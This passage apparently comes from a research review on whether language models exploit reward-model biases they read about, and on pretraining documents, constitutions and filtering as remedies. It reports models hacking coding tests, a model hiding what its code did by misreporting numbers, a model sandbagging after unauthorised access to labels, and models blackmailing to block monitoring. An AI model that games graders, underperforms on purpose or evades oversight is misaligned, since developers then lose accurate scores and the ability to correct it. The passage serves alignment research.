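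**How closely the features track quality.** Most of the invented biases are plainly unrelated to quality. In the descriptions that *Diff Mining* (2026) reproduces from the original experiment, reward models like characters in a story to appear in alphabetical order, and like answers in German to ask for a tip "even though users find this aggravating". Confident wording is related to quality, because people who know the answer usually do sound confident. A model would often have good reasons to use it, so an increase would be weak evidence that the model is exploiting a bias. The model could also discover that confidence is rewarded without any documents, since it already writes confidently some of the time.

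The contrast between the invented and real biases isn't complete. One of the invented held-out biases favours complimenting the user in Chinese, which is close to ordinary flattery. And the real preference for triple spaces is as arbitrary as any of the invented biases. Language models almost never put three spaces between words, so they would rarely discover the bonus by trial and error. If a model started using triple spaces after reading about Skywork-V2-8B, the obvious explanation would be that it learned to do so from what it read.

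A published bias may no longer exist, because developers read the same papers and can correct what they describe. Fein and colleagues reduced some biases by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity. In the oldest model, this lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. It didn't work for sycophancy, because the method couldn't separate the reward model's tendency to agree with mistaken users from its ability to recognise when a user was right. The published biases that survive will probably be the ones most closely tied to real quality.

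**Which grader is scoring the answer.** The invented documents describe reward models in general, as if all of them liked chocolate. A real model may face unit tests in one task, a reward model in the next and a language model as judge in a third, usually without knowing which. Suppose it believes with probability q that the grader rewards a feature by g points, and otherwise that the grader penalises it by l points. Its expected gain from adding the feature is

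q × g − (1 − q) × l

With the invented documents, q is close to 1. For long answers, q might be 0.6, with g = 1 and l = 2. The expected gain is then 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2, so a model trying to maximise reward would do better to ignore what it had read. Uncertainty is less of a reason to avoid confident wording, because all five reward models favoured it. Højmark and colleagues note that models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present, and that further training tends to reduce such mistakes. If so, a model is more likely to form accurate beliefs about weaknesses that keep affecting its score than about ones it has only read about.

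Heavy fine-tuning on documents can make a model organism write gibberish or bring up the documents' subject unprompted. A model in that state may exploit biases more readily than an ordinary model because the documents are so prominent in its memory. It may also be worse at deciding when a bias applies. Either way, the exploitation rates in these experiments are a poor estimate of the rates in an ordinary model.

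These differences make it unlikely that a model would exploit dozens of obscure published biases just because training had rewarded a few others. A model is more likely to exploit biases toward confident wording and agreement with users after reading about them. These biases are common across reward models, researchers have written about them for years, and the bias toward agreement, at least, is hard to remove. But reward can teach a model to exploit both directly, so reading about them may only make it learn faster or apply the habit where training did not reward it.

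### When the model knows more than its raters

A language model could know its raters' weaknesses better than they do. It may have read all the research on reward models, most of which paid raters have mostly not read. It also receives reward for a vast number of answers, so it has far more opportunity than any single rater to learn what earns a good score. The developer can still know about the weakness and test for it.

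The problem is worse if the developer doesn't know either. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the raters would still prefer the flawed answers. The usual ways of finding biases could also fail. Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias only if the reward model favors it and the judge doesn't. If the judge has the same weakness, J(A) rises above 0.5, and their search discards the feature as a genuine improvement. Comparing the reward model with people who share the weakness would fail in the same way.

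Suppose a reward model, a language model acting as judge and most human raters all overlook a certain kind of mistake in long calculations. A model that had learned this could put less effort into those calculations without lowering its scores in training or evaluation. Its scores might even rise, since it could spend the effort on things the raters do notice. Someone would discover the problem only by checking the calculations without relying on any of the three.

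Two recent cases suggest how this might look. When peralice first skimmed the runs in which the grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the model's explanations were convincing enough to suggest that the grader was at fault. A closer look showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the solutions did. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model in this second case was clearly thinking about what a checker would notice, though neither case shows detailed knowledge of a rater's weaknesses.

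Correcting known exploits may not stop such a model. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training against a reward-seeking model's misbehaviour might only change its beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings, without stopping it from seeking reward. It would then drop the exploits that developers had learned to penalise and keep those they had missed. Fein and colleagues warn of a similar problem in reward models, where correcting a single feature can shift a bias to related features instead of removing it.

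This scenario goes well beyond the existing experiments, in which the researchers who set the rewards knew which biases they were testing and had usually invented them. No experiment appears to have given a model accurate information about a real weakness unknown to its raters, rewarded it for exploiting other weaknesses, and then checked whether it exploited the first one too. Nor has anyone shown that a model can work out an unpublished weakness from the published ones, which it would need to do to stay ahead of a developer who reads the same papers.

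Researchers could begin with Skywork-V2-8B, since they already know several of its biases. They could train one copy of a language model on accurate documents about these biases and another on documents that reverse the claim about triple spaces, then train both with the real reward model. They would replace triple spaces with single spaces before scoring each answer, so that triple spaces earned no reward. If only the copy trained on accurate documents began to put three spaces between words, exploitation would have spread from weaknesses that were rewarded in training to one that the model knew only from reading. Repeating the test with invented details would matter more to users, but it would be harder because the reward model's preference for them is difficult to remove from the score.

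## Whether the effect lasts and whether other documents can change it

Developers could remove text about graders' weaknesses from the training data, add other text to counter it, or leave it in and change the training that follows. No published experiment appears to have tried any of these with text about reward-model biases. The closest experiments varied the training text about misbehaving AI systems or reward hacking, then checked how much difference this made after further training.

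### Pretraining with more or less text about misbehaving AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which let them remove text from the training data as well as add it. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in midtraining.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on data from which they had removed most text about AI. They used a list of terms to remove any document that contained "RLHF", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that mentioned an intelligent machine together with a negative word such as "manipulates". The list matched 9.3% of the pretraining data.

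The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The system chooses well in one model's documents and chooses the misaligned option, which goes against what developers or users intend, in the other's.

To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows results on the 2,671 questions after further training, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

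| Text about AI | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped far more than filtering out text. Doing both lowered the rate on the covered questions to 4% before further training, but after further training the filtering made little difference.

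The benefit of filtering may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The order affected the model trained on ordinary text the most, which may have pushed its score towards 50%.

The further training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. Afterwards, the model that had read misaligned examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. But when they added the misaligned examples only during midtraining, the model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time before further training and 42% after it, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. They trained only one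 model per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The aligned examples did not protect models from the effects of later training on bad behaviour. All four models began to give misaligned answers on other subjects after the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice. This spread from one narrow kind of misconduct to others is called emergent misalignment. Rewarding a model for exploiting a bias also trains it in narrow misconduct, so good examples in pretraining may offer little protection there either.

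### Reasoning training on a larger model

OpenAI used the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents with aligned examples (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number with misaligned examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

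| Tests | Aligned against misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Tice and colleagues | Aligned documents did better, but by less than in the original study | The model without documents came in between |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five tests, with one win each on the other two | Both sets of documents did as well or better |
| Tests of the model as an agent | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average |

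OpenAI reports that the harm from the misaligned documents tended to disappear with reasoning training, even on tests similar to the documents. The more realistic tests included ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to provoke deception, and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. Scores on all but one of the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning, which affected scores more than the documents did.

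Both sets of documents improved some of the chat scores, perhaps because both made AI safety more salient. Documents about honesty apparently made promises more salient for o3 in the same way.

Several differences could explain why the effect lasted in Tice and colleagues' study but faded in OpenAI's. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, their questions closely resembled their documents, and their models were much weaker. OpenAI also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

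The effect of documents about graders may not fade in the same way. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, and a story about a well-behaved or badly behaved AI doesn't help a model solve an equation. But a model can raise its score by using what it knows about a grader's weakness, so reinforcement learning might preserve that behavior.

### When later rewards conflict with the documents

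In Anthropic's experiments, the effect of documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution, then rewarded it for harmless behaviour. It kept its advantage over a model not trained on the documents. However, the reward and the documents both encouraged the same behaviour. The researchers do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking from tasks that encourage it.

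In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested that case. They taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. The training combined synthetic documents, sample conversations and reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded the model for following the constitution. They then trained the model on coding tasks where it could earn reward by cheating.

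The original gpt-oss-20b went from cheating on 3% of a set of impossible coding problems to 38%. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat. For about a quarter of the training, the researchers mixed in conversations that rewarded following the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, but this did not reduce the cheating.

The constitution still made a difference on tasks unlike those in the training, where the models trained on it exploited the grading about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training. In one such task, the researchers asked for a thank-you note and said they would grade it by counting phrases like "grateful".

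This suggests that teaching a model a rule against exploiting reward-model biases might not stop it from learning the exploits it is rewarded for, but might limit how far they spread. The comparison is loose because coding and writing thank-you notes differ from each other more than two biases in the same kind of answer do.

A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. Halfway through, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about the same. A model taught the constitution without its rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

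Some of what the models had learned faded even without a conflicting reward. The constitution also told them to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America. Their preference for the cheeses mostly survived further reinforcement learning, but their preference for America often weakened, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues studied only one small model, so it is hard to say why.

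### Documents that excuse reward hacking

If developers can't stop a model from learning to exploit its grader, they might at least change what else it learns. Pretraining text often presents reward hacking as a sign of a badly behaved AI, so a model rewarded for hacking may start to misbehave in other ways.

One remedy is an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. MacDiarmid and colleagues had used such prompts successfully. Jose and Stastny asked whether training the model on documents beforehand could have the same effect without changing the later training.

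The 56,000 documents, about 200 million tokens in total, presented reward hacking as useful to developers. One is a magazine article dated 2035 about the "Cooperative Debugging Paradigm". The researchers trained the Llama model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, then ran reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with a prompt that described two ways to cheat.

The documents seemed to work at first. The model approved of reward hacking, including its own, used the claim in practical tasks, and maintained it when another model argued against it.

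During reinforcement learning, the model trained on the documents learned to cheat faster and more reliably than the one trained without them, and nearly all of its runs were cheating after 10 to 15 steps. This is unsurprising, since the documents described hacking and praised it. Every run that learned to cheat, with or without the documents, ended up cheating almost every time.

The researchers then calculated a misalignment score for each run by averaging ten measures. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two measured whether the model would use blackmail to block a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for misconduct.

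All four runs with the documents scored higher than any of the five without them. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The documents and the prompts presented hacking in much the same way, but only the prompts prevented the misalignment.

Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone raised the blackmail measure from about 0 to about 0.9. The researchers are not sure why. Using ten or a hundred times as much ordinary text as synthetic text did not prevent the increase. The next table omits this measure.

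| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to cheat therefore raised the score about four times as much in the model trained on the documents. When the researchers instead trained this model on a version of the problems it could not cheat on, its score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from the cheating, not from reinforcement learning in general.

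### New associations and existing ones

Jose and Stastny's other documents did have the intended effect. These documents, about 19,000 in total, linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the ethical stance that actions should be judged by their results. The original Llama model did not strongly associate the two. It gave many more consequentialist reasons only after it had both been trained on the documents and learned to reward hack.

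Jose and Stastny conclude from this that documents add new associations more reliably than they override old ones. The invented link with consequentialism had no existing association to override, but the documents excusing reward hacking had to outweigh everything the model had read about it in pretraining. They think these documents may even have strengthened the association between hacking and misconduct.

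The researchers acknowledge that the distinction is a simplification. The documents that excused hacking also added a new association between hacking and being helpful. The experiments used only one model and one set of coding problems. Documents about the two specific ways to cheat might have worked better.

Another possible explanation is that the model accepted the documents and so regarded its own cheating as misconduct. The article from 2035 praises AI systems that find a loophole and report it, and contrasts them with those that exploit it silently. The reinforcement learning rewarded passing the tests, whether or not the model reported anything. The model judged its own cheating favourably, which counts against this explanation, but researchers could test it directly with documents that approve of silent cheating.

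The inoculation prompts are not fully reliable either. One of them worked inconsistently on the model trained on the documents, and Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models.

The experiments with invented biases may have worked so well partly because those biases were new associations, but no one has tested whether the distinction between new and existing associations matters for reward-model biases.

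Models usually already have associations with real weaknesses in reward models. For example, a model has read a lot of text in which experts sound confident, and training may already have rewarded it for sounding confident. Documents saying that graders no longer care about confident wording would have to counteract both influences. They would probably work better for an obscure bias, such as the one towards triple spaces, but a model is unlikely to exploit that bias anyway.

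The effect of false counter-documents would also be easy to reverse. Baines and colleagues reversed the effect of their documents with only 2% conflicting examples, and a grader that still favoured confident wording would produce such examples throughout training. Documents about a bias that developers had corrected would not have this problem.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false can come to believe the claim. Documents that repeatedly deny a bias might therefore teach it. It would be safer to describe how the grader assigns rewards, for example by checking each factual claim against a source.

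Developers might instead write documents that condemn exploiting graders. Models should learn these easily because they agree with existing training data. But if the documents strengthen the model's association between exploitation and misconduct, and training then rewards exploitation anyway, the model could behave worse in other ways. This makes such documents a poor substitute for correcting the reward.

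### The costs of filtering

Removing the text from the training data avoids the need to override it. Tice and colleagues' filter would remove almost every paper on reward-model biases, because the term "RLHF" is enough to exclude a document. It would also remove papers on how to correct those biases and a lot of harmless text. For example, it removed a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. The researchers designed the filter to miss as little as possible and consider it unsuitable for training commercial models.

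Anthropic has tested more precise filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including classifiers trained on labelled examples. But even a perfect filter for text about reward-model biases would remove useful information, because developers need papers that reveal a weakness in order to correct it.

A model could also learn some of a grader's weaknesses without reading about them. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any AI smart enough to be dangerous can work out basic strategic facts. A model could plausibly predict from what it knows about people that a grader would favor confident wording. It is much less plausible that a model would predict a preference for triple spaces, since there is no obvious reason why a grader would like them. Filtering would therefore work better against arbitrary quirks than against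 weaknesses that graders share with people.

Removing individual documents may not stop a model from learning a fact, even one it couldn't guess. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans explains that models can combine clues from training examples that each look harmless. For example, a filter might remove every paper on sycophancy in reward models but leave thousands of pages of advice on flattering customers.

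Filtering could also make models less useful for alignment research, because they would understand AI much less well. Someone replying for the research team gave this warning in an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, and said the team did not expect to recommend removing text about AI. The team's filtered model had already shown a possible sign of the problem. Its answers were closer to random on personality tests that asked how an AI would respond, which the team attributes to a poor understanding of how AI systems should behave.

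Developers use language models to judge answers and to search for biases in reward models. A judge that was not trained on any text about the appeal of confident wording would probably be less able to guard against it. Filtering such text out of every model's training data could therefore leave judges with more weaknesses, while the models they score still discovered some of them by trial and error.

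Researchers could instead stop publishing the weaknesses they find. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends sharing new ideas about how AI could cause harm only with people who can act on them, but accepts that this would make useful work harder for researchers outside the main organisations. This drawback would be especially serious for open reward models, because anyone can build on them and their creators have no list of users to warn.

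A compromise would be to restrict when a model can use the information. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method for confining knowledge with both good and harmful uses to separate modules that developers can switch on or off. Developers could switch off a module about graders while a grader is scoring the model in training, then switch it on in a copy used to look for the grader's flaws. Nobody appears to have tried this with knowledge of graders, and the model could still learn their weaknesses from its rewards while the module was off.
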